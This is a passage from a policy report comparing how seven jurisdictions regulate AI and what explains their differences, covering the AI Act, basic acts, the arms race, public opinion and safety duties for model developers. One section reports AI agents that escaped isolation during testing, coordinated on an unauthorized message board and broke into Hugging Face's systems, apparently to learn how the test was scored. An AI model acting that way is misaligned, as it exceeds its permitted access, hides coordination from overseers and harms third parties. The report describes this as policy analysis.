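Bradford also expected the American model to lose its appeal, leaving other countries to choose between the European and Chinese ones. That has not yet happened with AI rules. Only 22 per cent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found are in binding law, and more than half of those are in the European Union and Brazil.

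Huq (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, argues that interests explain more than ideas do. The US government has subsidised its technology industry for decades, and the CHIPS Act authorised about $39 billion in manufacturing incentives. These subsidies are hard to reconcile with a preference for leaving markets alone. European law also resembles American law more than Bradford's labels suggest. It has long had similar legal shields for social media companies, and enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has been slow. Huq cites a report by the privacy group noyb that authorities had left some 85 per cent of complaints undecided after five years.

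Huq also complains that the theory is hard to test. Bradford says that each model describes only a central tendency, so a defender can concede any counterexample and keep the model. The industrial explanation has a similar problem when it fits both light and heavy rules. Huq does accept the Chinese model as a distinct type if it is defined by the use of censorship, surveillance and market restrictions for political control.

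Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, agree that history shapes European law but dispute that the law is rights-based. They compare the European Union with the United States on privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation. In their view, European lawmakers use rights as tools for managing risk and keeping a union of many states stable. If rights drove the law, AI rules should mainly give individuals new claims against companies, whereas risk management should mainly lead to required assessments and documentation before a product goes on sale. Most of the AI Act's duties are of the second kind.

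Kumar and colleagues extend the comparison beyond the three big powers. They coded 24 policy documents from 2018 to 2025 and found five models: rights-based in the European Union, market-driven in the United States, state-centric in China, a hybrid in Australia, Japan and Singapore, and a developmental one in India. They attribute the differences to long-established political and economic institutions, but they measured the AI policies themselves, including how each region allocates risk and regulatory authority. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the policies differ than that institutions caused the differences.

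### The older laws behind each set of AI rules

The case for legal tradition is easier to check against particular statutes than against national models.

The European Union's AI Act began as a product-safety law, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024). A company that sells toys or lifts in the Union must assess their risks, keep technical records and attach the CE mark before sale. The Act takes the same approach to high-risk AI systems. The European Parliament then added protections for fundamental rights, against pressure from the European Commission, which had proposed the law. Like the GDPR, the Act applies to companies outside Europe.

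China's AI rules come from its controls on online content. In 2017 the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms decided what each user saw, which weakened the party's control over public debate. This backlash led to the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which borrowed many parts from earlier internet rules and never mentions "artificial intelligence" (Sheehan 2024, *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*).

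The regulation also created a registry in which companies describe how they train and use their algorithms. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) shows that the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, used the same registry for synthetic media in 2022 and for chatbots in 2023. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI in January 2026.

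Some parts of the Chinese rules have other origins. A magazine article in 2020 described how algorithms endangered food-delivery workers, and after a public outcry officials added protections for the workers. Tencent persuaded officials to use the term "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes", which sounded worse.

The United Kingdom has separate regulators for finance, competition, medicines, communications and personal data, and in 2023 the government asked regulators like these to handle AI within their own fields. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) notes that the government's policy paper had no binding requirements.

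Japanese ministries have long steered companies through recommendations that have no legal force, a practice called administrative guidance. Some older laws, including the one on equal employment, let officials publish the names of companies that ignore their recommendations. The AI law of 2025 also relies on advice and publicity. KeAi's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*, a summary of a review by Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama, says this works because Japanese companies care about compliance and reputation, and because ministries and organised business coordinate closely.

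Wang and Yokoyama also give economic reasons for the law. Japan has labour shortages, an ageing population and low use of AI, so its government worries more about people not using AI than about the risks of using it. This suggests that Japan wanted to promote AI for economic reasons, and thought it could manage without penalties because of its legal tradition.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave more than 100 tasks to over 50 federal bodies, mostly building on existing laws and agencies. Its reporting duty for the largest models rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congress has never enacted a general privacy law, so state courts, legislatures and attorneys general developed much of the country's privacy law, and states have filled the gap on AI too. But their AI laws do not always follow American tradition. Huq notes that Colorado's 2024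 law sorts systems by risk, much as the European AI Act does.

For AI, South Korea and Taiwan used the basic act, a type of statute common in East Asia that translators also call a framework or fundamental act. It sets aims and principles for a whole field, assigns responsibilities within the government and leaves much of the detail to decrees or later laws. Japan passed a basic act on science and technology in 1995, Taiwan in 1999 and South Korea in 2001. When legislators turned to AI, they already had a model for promoting a technology and setting principles for it in one statute.

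### A prediction about other technologies

Borrowing from older laws does not by itself show that legal tradition shapes AI rules more than industry does, because a government with an industrial motive would also borrow from them. Comparing AI with other technologies can help separate the two explanations. If tradition matters more, a country's AI rules should resemble its rules for other technologies, whether or not it has an industry to protect, but if industry matters more, its rules should be lighter for technologies where home companies are strong.

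The European Union fits the prediction based on legal tradition well. It puts binding duties on social media companies, most of which are foreign. It also requires chemical companies to register their substances, with safety data, before selling them, even though Europe has some of the world's largest chemical producers.

The evidence from China is more mixed. The government used antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent, two of the country's most successful companies, which suggests that political control can outweigh industrial interest. But it also promotes Chinese technology companies, and Bradford's state-driven model includes both aims.

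Legal tradition explains the American record less well. Congress gave American platforms broad protection from liability for what their users post. In 2024 it ordered ByteDance, a Chinese company, to sell TikTok or face a ban. Huq notes that the official worry was about data, although many American apps also collect and sell personal data. Industrial interest or rivalry with China could explain why the foreign company got much harsher treatment, but legal tradition does not.

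Predicting AI rules from legal tradition also requires deciding which older technology AI resembles. All seven jurisdictions require drug companies to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it. Tradition therefore predicts strict licensing everywhere, including in the United States, if AI is like a medicine, but few duties before release if it is like software. A forecaster has to choose the comparison before reading the AI law, for example by looking at which regulator took up AI first and what that regulator did before. This works for China, where the Cyberspace Administration's earlier work would have suggested rules about content. It works less well for the United States, where dozens of agencies were involved.

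### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union and the United Kingdom have very different AI rules, although both are mainly adopters and their best models trail the frontier by similar margins. If industrial position decided the rules, theirs should be alike. Schwab and colleagues count 26 binding provisions in EU law that bear on general-purpose AI, including duties on the companies that build the models. The United Kingdom has 12, all in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. This fits the British habit of regulating one field at a time.

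But the British and European legal traditions overlap more than this comparison suggests. Until it left the Union in 2020, the United Kingdom applied EU product-safety and data-protection law, and it kept much of that law afterwards, including its own version of the GDPR. A forecast made in 2020 from the statutes alone would probably have predicted similar AI rules for both.

The EU and Britain differed more in their institutions than in their laws. The European Commission's main job is to propose common rules so that companies can sell across 27 countries, and Mei and Sag trace the EU's regulatory style to its need to hold separate states together. A British government can leave AI to existing regulators and delay a bill for years.

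Supporters of the industrial explanation could attribute the difference to market size, which makes developers less likely to leave the Union. The Online Safety Act is some evidence against this, because Parliament imposed binding duties on large platforms, most of them American, and accepted the risk that some would leave. Still, ministers may worry more about losing frontier models and the associated data centres than about losing a social network. On balance, the comparison slightly favours legal tradition over industrial position as the explanation.

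### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan both chose a basic act, although their industrial positions differ because South Korea develops models as well as making chips. The difference is smaller by the test Schwab and colleagues use, which is whether a company has trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. They put both among the jurisdictions without a frontier developer. Still, the shared choice of a basic act suggests that regional legal habits, or copying between neighbours, influenced the form of legislation.

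The two acts differ in content. South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample whose own legislation imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. Its basic act and the decree under it include a compute threshold. Taiwan's binding provisions that affect general-purpose AI are in two sectoral statutes, and its general framework for classifying AI risks has no legal force.

Industrial strategy may explain this difference. South Korea set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and according to published estimates no Korean company had trained a model that large by July 2026. The duties that depend on the threshold therefore fell only on foreign developers, if on anyone, as the protectionist version of the industrial explanation predicts. Taiwan fits that explanation less well, because the table of predictions gave a chip maker moderate binding duties. The two cases therefore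 support legal tradition as an explanation of the kind of statute, but not of how much it demands.

### Form, strictness and timing

Legal tradition also leaves some details of AI rules unexplained. In April 2023 China's internet regulator published a draft that required chatbot providers to ensure that training data and outputs were "true and accurate". The final version came out a few months later and was, according to Sheehan, significantly less restrictive, although neither the regulator nor the wider system of content control had changed. In Europe, product-safety law had no compute threshold to copy. Chun and colleagues report that the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations was a compromise between sides that wanted 10²⁴ and 10²⁶.

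Legal tradition also has trouble explaining the timing of AI rules, because it changes slowly and AI policy often changes quickly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 took them by surprise. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, 15 months after Biden signed it, though the American legal system had changed little in that time.

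Supporters of the legal-tradition explanation can reply that a rule's strictness depends partly on its form. Schwab and colleagues examined five sets of guidance on AI in finance, none of them a statute, and classed 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable because a supervisor wrote them for companies it already oversees. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". An interviewee said that commercial chatbots in Chile began to identify themselves as AI after the consumer agency merely recommended it. A researcher who counted only statutes and fines would record all of these as weak rules.

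Older regulations also limit what new rules cover. If a country relies on its existing reporting systems, even a serious AI failure may not have to be reported unless it causes a data breach, service outage or suspicious payment. A government can therefore end up with lenient AI rules without intending to.

The reply is convincing for banks and shops, which have regulators they deal with every year. It is less convincing for frontier developers, most of which are based outside the countries that rely on guidance. Wang and Yokoyama caution that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare, high-impact events, which are a main reason for regulating frontier models. They also think Japan's decision to write AI promotion into law could make binding rules harder to add later, although the government could change course when it revises its AI plan each year.

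## The case that rivalry, incidents and public opinion shape AI rules

The political explanation looks for causes that can change as quickly as AI policy does, and there are four main candidates.

If rivalry between states shapes AI rules, the rules should be lightest in countries whose leaders see AI as a security contest, regardless of who profits from the industry. If incidents shape the rules, new ones should follow soon after a visible harm and address that kind of harm, whether or not the country has AI companies. If public opinion shapes them, rules should be strictest where people worry most about AI, especially where governments face elections. If governments mostly copy each other, later laws should resemble an influential earlier one.

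These causes can push policy in opposite directions. A president may face a worried public and a fear of losing to China at the same time, so a forecaster has to decide beforehand which will affect policy more.

### The arms race as an argument against rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each extra month of speed does more for national security than oversight could, so a country should win the race first and write the rules later. This makes sense only if an early lead lasts, safety rules slow developers substantially, and reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty release takes away.

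Abiri rejects all three assumptions. On the first, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on a public ranking fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. On the second, Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty.

For predicting rules, though, the belief's influence on officials matters more than its truth. American politicians talk as if it influences them. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race," he argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, without European-style regulation. In Paris that February, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.

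Chinese President Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology and that the country must master advanced chips and basic software. Abiri also attributes part of the softening of China's 2023 chatbot rules to competition with the United States. The final version dropped a general requirement for licences before release but kept the content controls and security assessments. Abiri concedes that the Chinese evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders cannot see how officials in Beijing make decisions.

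Arguments about the AI race do not always prevail. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which supporters said the United States needed to avoid losing to China. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Many of the senators who voted to remove it also wanted to beat China, so the argument apparently did not decide their votes.

Rivalry is hard to separate from protecting home companies as a motive because the two usually lead to the same rules. When OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state AI rules in 2025, it warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the government instead. If officials adopt such a proposal, an observer cannot easily tell whether they feared China or wanted to help OpenAI, and the officials may not know themselves.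 Abiri thinks the belief that deregulation helps a country win the AI race survives partly because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

Comparing the United States and China makes it harder to separate the effects of rivalry and industrial strategy. They are the main rivals and also the two largest model developers, so both explanations predict light rules for them. Cases where the two motives conflict are more useful.

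Export controls are one such case, although they show what motivates a government rather than what safety rules it will adopt. In 2025 Nvidia expected new restrictions on sales to China to cost it $8 billion in a single quarter. A government that cared only about its companies' profits would be unlikely to have imposed them on its most important chip designer. But the restrictions also hold back the Chinese competitors of American model companies, so a supporter of the industrial explanation could say the government put one domestic industry ahead of another. The government's later move towards licensing sales of the stronger H200 chip suggests that it began to give Nvidia's interests somewhat more weight again.

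France and Germany resisted duties on general-purpose models during the AI Act negotiations, when France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had the most to lose. Neither country was in a military race with China, so protecting domestic companies explains their position better than military rivalry does, although French politicians also speak of making Europe independent of American technology.

A third kind of case is a rule that would improve national security but burden domestic companies, such as compulsory government testing of models for help with weapons or compulsory protection of weights against theft. Rivalry with other countries gives governments a reason to adopt such rules, but protecting their own industry gives them a reason not to. Anthropic asked in 2025 for federal agencies to develop the capacity to test powerful models quickly, so some companies would accept part of such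 a rule. The White House Accord of September 2026 contained only voluntary commitments, which fits the industrial explanation better.

The timing of American policy does not support the rivalry explanation either. President Trump revoked Biden's order in the same week of January 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's best public one. But the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its 2024 platform, so the release cannot have caused it.

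### Grok and Hugging Face

In other fields, safety laws have often followed disasters. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine killed about 100 people in the United States, and the next year Congress required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe. AI has not had a comparable disaster, but governments had to react to two serious incidents in 2026.

The first involved Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to alter photographs so that real women, and in some cases children, appeared nearly naked, and it often produced the images. About a dozen jurisdictions acted within a month. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. India's technology ministry gave X 72 hours to report what action it had taken. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission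 opened one under the EU's law on online platforms. Officials in Japan and South Korea pressed the company to act, and California's attorney general began an investigation.

Countries that adopt AI, develop models or make chips all reacted, as the political explanation predicts, but some reacted more forcefully than others. The governments that blocked Grok had no AI company of similar size to protect, while the US investigation came from a state government. That same month, the US defence secretary announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks. The industrial explanation can account for this difference, but so can American law, which makes it much harder to block an online service.

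The episode also shows that incidents have a limited role in producing new law. Most of these governments used powers they already had, and sexual images of children were illegal in nearly all of their jurisdictions. The British government moved faster to criminalise "nudification" tools, but it had announced the ban in December 2025, before the scandal. Incidents may therefore affect when governments act more than what they decide to do.

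The second incident had fewer obvious victims. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

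No regulator had a procedure ready for this incident. Writing in the newsletter *AI* in late September, Parekh (2026) summarised governments' response to it and other AI incidents as "debating, drafting and waiting". California sued OpenAI in November.

The main collective response, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), came on 21 September. Leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission, and the office of Finland's president published it. The statement refers to recent AI systems that evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, though it does not mention Hugging Face. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new international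 institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

*Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists other policies that appeared in the same month, including an Australian bill on an AI "kill switch" and version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The Chinese framework was probably due regardless of Hugging Face, since China had published the first two versions in September 2024 and September 2025.

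Of the seven jurisdictions, only the European Union signed the September call at launch. Germany signed but France did not (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). On 9 November France, Japan, the United Kingdom and six other countries signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral.

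The Paris text is weaker than the September statement, whose signatories wanted mandatory testing. In Paris, developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They did commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies also recognised the value of sharing information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control, but agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. The French safety group CeSIA said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). France, which trails in model development, did not sign the September statement but signed the Paris text alongside its leading AI company.

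All three adopters among the seven jurisdictions (the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom) signed one of the two texts at launch. None of the three model developers did, and neither did Taiwan. If three of the seven had signed at random, the chance that they would be the three adopters is one in 35. This seems to support the industrial explanation, but Taiwan's absence means little because it is not a UN member and most governments do not recognise it as a state. Without Taiwan, the chance rises to one in 20. Canada, where the model company Cohere is based, signed both texts, which counts against the pattern.

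Rivalry would also explain why the United States and China did not sign. Only South Korea's absence is better explained by industrial position than by rivalry, and a single missing signature on non-binding documents is weak evidence. South Korea had hosted an AI safety summit in 2024 and already had binding duties for developers, so its government is very unlikely to have objected to safety commitments in general.

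### What the public wants

Lawmakers may also respond to what voters want. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults through an online panel in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents first rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7.

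The survey then included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options and researchers infer their priorities from those choices. Each respondent judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, came from government or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a proposal.

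A safety aim raised that chance by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either other feature.

| Country | Average support for regulation (1–7) | Preference for safety over innovation | Who should regulate | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically significant | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | International |
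| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Moderate | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Moderate | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Weak | No clear preference | International |

These preferences predict the rules poorly. The British are among the strongest supporters of regulation and of putting safety first, but the United Kingdom places no binding duty on developers of general-purpose models. Germans support regulation slightly less than Americans do, yet the EU's AI Act applies in Germany. The four countries at the top of the table differ by only 0.29 points, so small differences in opinion would have to explain very large differences in law.

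China's first place is also doubtful, because Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to a different way of using rating scales. The survey did not cover Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, so it did not measure opinion in the countries where industrial position varies most.

The personal characteristics that most strongly predicted support for regulation were high education, which added 0.66 points compared with low education, a high perceived risk from AI (0.63), high income (0.62) and being over 65 (0.60). Political ideology and trust in government made little difference. The analysis was exploratory and not preregistered, so these results need confirming.

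Wealthier and better-educated people do not necessarily want the strictest rules. In another exploratory comparison, the effect of a safety aim on people's choices was 8.5 percentage points smaller among those with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Most ministers and senior officials belong to the first group, which may help to explain why governments put less weight on safety than the public does, even without lobbying.

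Industry may also shape public opinion. Respondents in China and the United States, which lead in AI, were less interested in international regulation than those in the other five countries. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade policy, where people's views tend to reflect their country's competitive position. If Chinese respondents care less about safety because they expect AI to make the country richer, then agreement between opinion and rules in China would not count against the industrial explanation. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show which came first.

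### Attention and the timing of rules

Public opinion may matter mainly when people are paying attention. An informal statistical analysis covering 2015 to 2025 compared news coverage of AI in a large global database, Google searches, and a hand-made list of regulatory events. Regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 1.00 a month afterwards. AI coverage was also at its most positive in the later period, which is some evidence against the idea that alarming news drives regulation.

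Searches were more informative than news coverage. The volume of coverage did not improve predictions of regulatory events once the analysis accounted for search interest. More searches predicted more positive coverage later (p = 0.006, so chance alone would rarely produce a link this strong), but positive coverage did not predict more searches (p = 0.905). Journalists may therefore have followed the public's interest in AI more than they created it.

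The tests could not show whether attention leads to regulation. Public interest, news coverage, new laws and more capable models all increased together, and any of them could have driven the others. The monthly rates imply only about 50 regulatory events in the whole period, which is very few for separating these causes. A worldwide count also cannot explain why governments that noticed ChatGPT at the same time adopted different rules.

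Public attention may have put AI on every government's agenda, but the order in which governments acted suggests that existing legal powers affected how quickly each could respond. Italy's privacy regulator used the GDPR to restrict ChatGPT 120 days after its release. China's chatbot rules took effect after 258 days and Biden signed his executive order after 334, and both also drew on existing law. EU negotiators, who were writing a new statute, took 373 days to agree on the AI Act.

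### The Brussels effect in South Korea and Taiwan

Governments may also adopt rules because another government already has. In the best-known version, which Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect, EU rules spread beyond the Union because its market is too large to ignore. Companies may follow an EU rule everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. Apple, for example, switched iPhones worldwide to USB-C charging ports after the EU required it. Companies that already comply may then ask their own governments to adopt similar rules, so that local competitors face the same costs.

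Governments can also gain directly from copying another jurisdiction's rules. Under EU privacy law, personal data can flow freely to a country if the European Commission finds that the country protects data adequately. Japan and South Korea obtained this finding, which gave them a reason to keep their privacy laws close to the GDPR. The AI Act has no close equivalent, so governments gain less by copying it.

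South Korea passed its basic act on AI in December 2024, about six months after the EU adopted the AI Act. The Korean act's "high-impact" category resembles the EU's high-risk systems, and both laws use a compute threshold. But the Korean threshold is ten times the EU's and matches the one in Biden's executive order. Korean fines are also much smaller, capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), whereas the EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

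South Korea seems to have borrowed European concepts but applied them much more lightly. Copying the EU doesn't explain South Korea's threshold, which officials there may have chosen to match the American one or to lighten the burden on Korean companies.

Taiwan's legislature passed its act a year later, when it could study both the European and the Korean laws. It also adopted risk classification, but not the compute threshold or the fines. Taiwan's biggest exporters have little reason to want closer alignment with EU rules, because the AI Act regulates AI systems and models, not the chips and servers that Taiwan sells. A country's industrial position may therefore affect whether it copies those rules.

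If companies follow EU rules worldwide, other governments may have less reason to adopt similar ones, because a government such as Taiwan's gains less from requiring tests that the EU already requires. But companies can treat Europe separately, as Meta and Apple did when they delayed releases there, and then other governments have more reason to write their own rules.

Abiri cites a commentary by Brian Chen on a "Washington Effect", in which the US government presses its allies to regulate less. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all depend on American military support and sell heavily to American customers. South Korea passed an AI act with binding duties a month before President Trump returned to office in January 2025. Japan and Taiwan passed theirs afterwards, without penalties. This timing is consistent with American pressure, but Japan's preference for guidance is much older than the Trump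 administration, and Taiwan never had a draft with duties as strict as Europe's that Washington could have weakened.

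## Safety duties on model developers in seven jurisdictions

Governments place two kinds of safety duties on AI companies, and a country can be strict about one and lenient about the other. Catastrophic-risk duties cover harm that a powerful model could do to very large numbers of people, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Content duties cover what a product says or shows to users, for example when it produces a faked photograph or poses as a human.

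The industrial explanation applies best to catastrophic-risk duties, because these fall on the few companies that train the largest models. Content duties fall on a far larger group, including shops and newspapers that build someone else's model into an app. Counting all binding AI rules would rank China among the strictest governments in the world, but counting only binding catastrophic-risk duties would put it next to the United States.

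Governments mostly agree on what a careful developer should do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and commitments from the United States, the European Union and industry. Four measures recur: a written safety framework, publication of at least part of it, an assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risks. Nearly all nine also include measures to protect models from theft.

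Many companies had already promised much of this when they signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. The signatories include China's Zhipu, South Korea's Naver and the leading American companies. The larger difference between governments is therefore whether they make these measures mandatory.

### The European Union

The AI Act imposes duties on all companies that build general-purpose models, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". Every company must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, although developers of open models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

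The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. An Nvidia H100 chip has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A cluster of 10,000 running at a third of that speed would reach 10²⁵ operations in about five weeks and 10²⁶, the threshold in South Korea, in nearly a year.

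Developers of these larger models have four further duties:

- evaluate the model, partly by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack

The Act gives little detail on how to do this. Independent experts filled in the details in a 2025 Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply. Its safety chapter lists four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model around the time of release. They have two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and longer for less urgent cases. The Code also calls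 for outside evaluators in most cases, and CSIS points out that the Act does not require them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

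The threshold counts against the protectionist version of the industrial explanation. If European legislators had wanted to burden foreign developers and spare their own, they would have set it above Mistral's models. Epoch AI estimated that Mistral used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train Mistral Large 2 in 2024, twice the threshold. The Union's leading developer therefore has largely the same duties as Google, apart from some simplified procedures for smaller companies. Most of the cost still falls on American companies, as forecast for an adopter, but this would happen without any protectionist design because they build most of the largest models.

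### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials called the act's safety duties for frontier AI a world first. However, the European Union's duties had applied for five months by then.

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Framework Act covers an AI system only if it meets three conditions (윤 2026, *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*). Its training must have used at least 10²⁶ operations, it must use state-of-the-art technology, and there must be reason to fear that it could gravely endanger people's basic rights. The company must then identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must also send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT (Future of Privacy Forum, *South Korea's New AI Framework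 Act*).

Together these conditions are harder to meet than the compute threshold alone. In January the ministry believed that no model in the world met them, according to Jie. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, took more than 10²⁶ operations. Perhaps the ministry doubted such estimates, which developers rarely confirm, or thought that Grok 3 failed one of the other two conditions. Either way, officials have a lot of discretion over whom the duty covers.

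The ministry can inspect a company's premises and order it to correct a breach. A company that breaches the safety duty faces a fine only if it ignores such an order, and the fine is at most 30 million won. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million, almost 30,000 times as much.

Even this small fine is on hold. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties but agreed to suspend the fines. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, adds that the ministry will generally put off investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. A company that ignored Article 32 throughout 2026 would therefore break the law but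 probably not be fined.

Min, a privacy lawyer, calls the Act's regulatory functions "largely symbolic" in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion article about the draft decree. Min quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect of the grace period as identical to a moratorium on regulation. Min's judgment may be too harsh on the content rules, which require companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and to label realistic fakes, but it seems about right so far for frontier models.

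One Korean duty falls only on foreign companies. An AI company without an office in the country must appoint a local representative if it passes any of three thresholds, such as a million daily Korean users. The representative submits the company's safety results and deals with the ministry. This duty is weak evidence of protectionism, because it costs a large company little and governments often require foreign online companies to provide a local contact for officials.

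### The United States and the United Kingdom

No US federal law places a general duty on developers to test their models for catastrophic risks or to reduce those risks. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, as saying that the White House was studying an order under which such models would have to be "proven safe" before release.

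The order President Trump issued in June was much weaker. It created a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House Accord of September added more voluntary commitments, and several states have passed binding laws.

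The government did impose one binding restriction on 12 June, when it used export controls to stop people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The restriction required no safety test, and it cut a leading American company off from its foreign customers. Rivalry between states explains this better than concern for home industry does. The restriction does not seem to have been a lasting policy of keeping such models within the US, because Anthropic has since released a newer version of Fable for general use.

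The United Kingdom also relies on voluntary access. The government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test powerful models, sometimes before release, with developers' permission. They can warn a developer about a dangerous capability but have no legal power to demand access or stop a release. *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英…"최첨단 AI 접근권만 막힐 듯"* (진, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the government had ruled out its own AI law.

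The United States and Britain both have binding content rules. The Take It Down Act of 2025 gives American platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, after the person shown complains. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. As a share of revenue, that is more than three times the maximum EU fine for a developer that ignores catastrophic risk.

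### Japan and Taiwan

The AI statutes in Japan and Taiwan place most of their duties on the government. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with official AI policy. If AI has harmed people's rights, the government can investigate and give advice. It can also request information and disclose its findings (Prabhakar et al.).

The Act has no compute threshold and does not mention catastrophic risk as a separate problem. Japan's guidelines for business, first published in 2024, do ask developers of the most advanced systems to identify and reduce risks before release. The guidelines follow a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023, and companies can ignore them without penalty.

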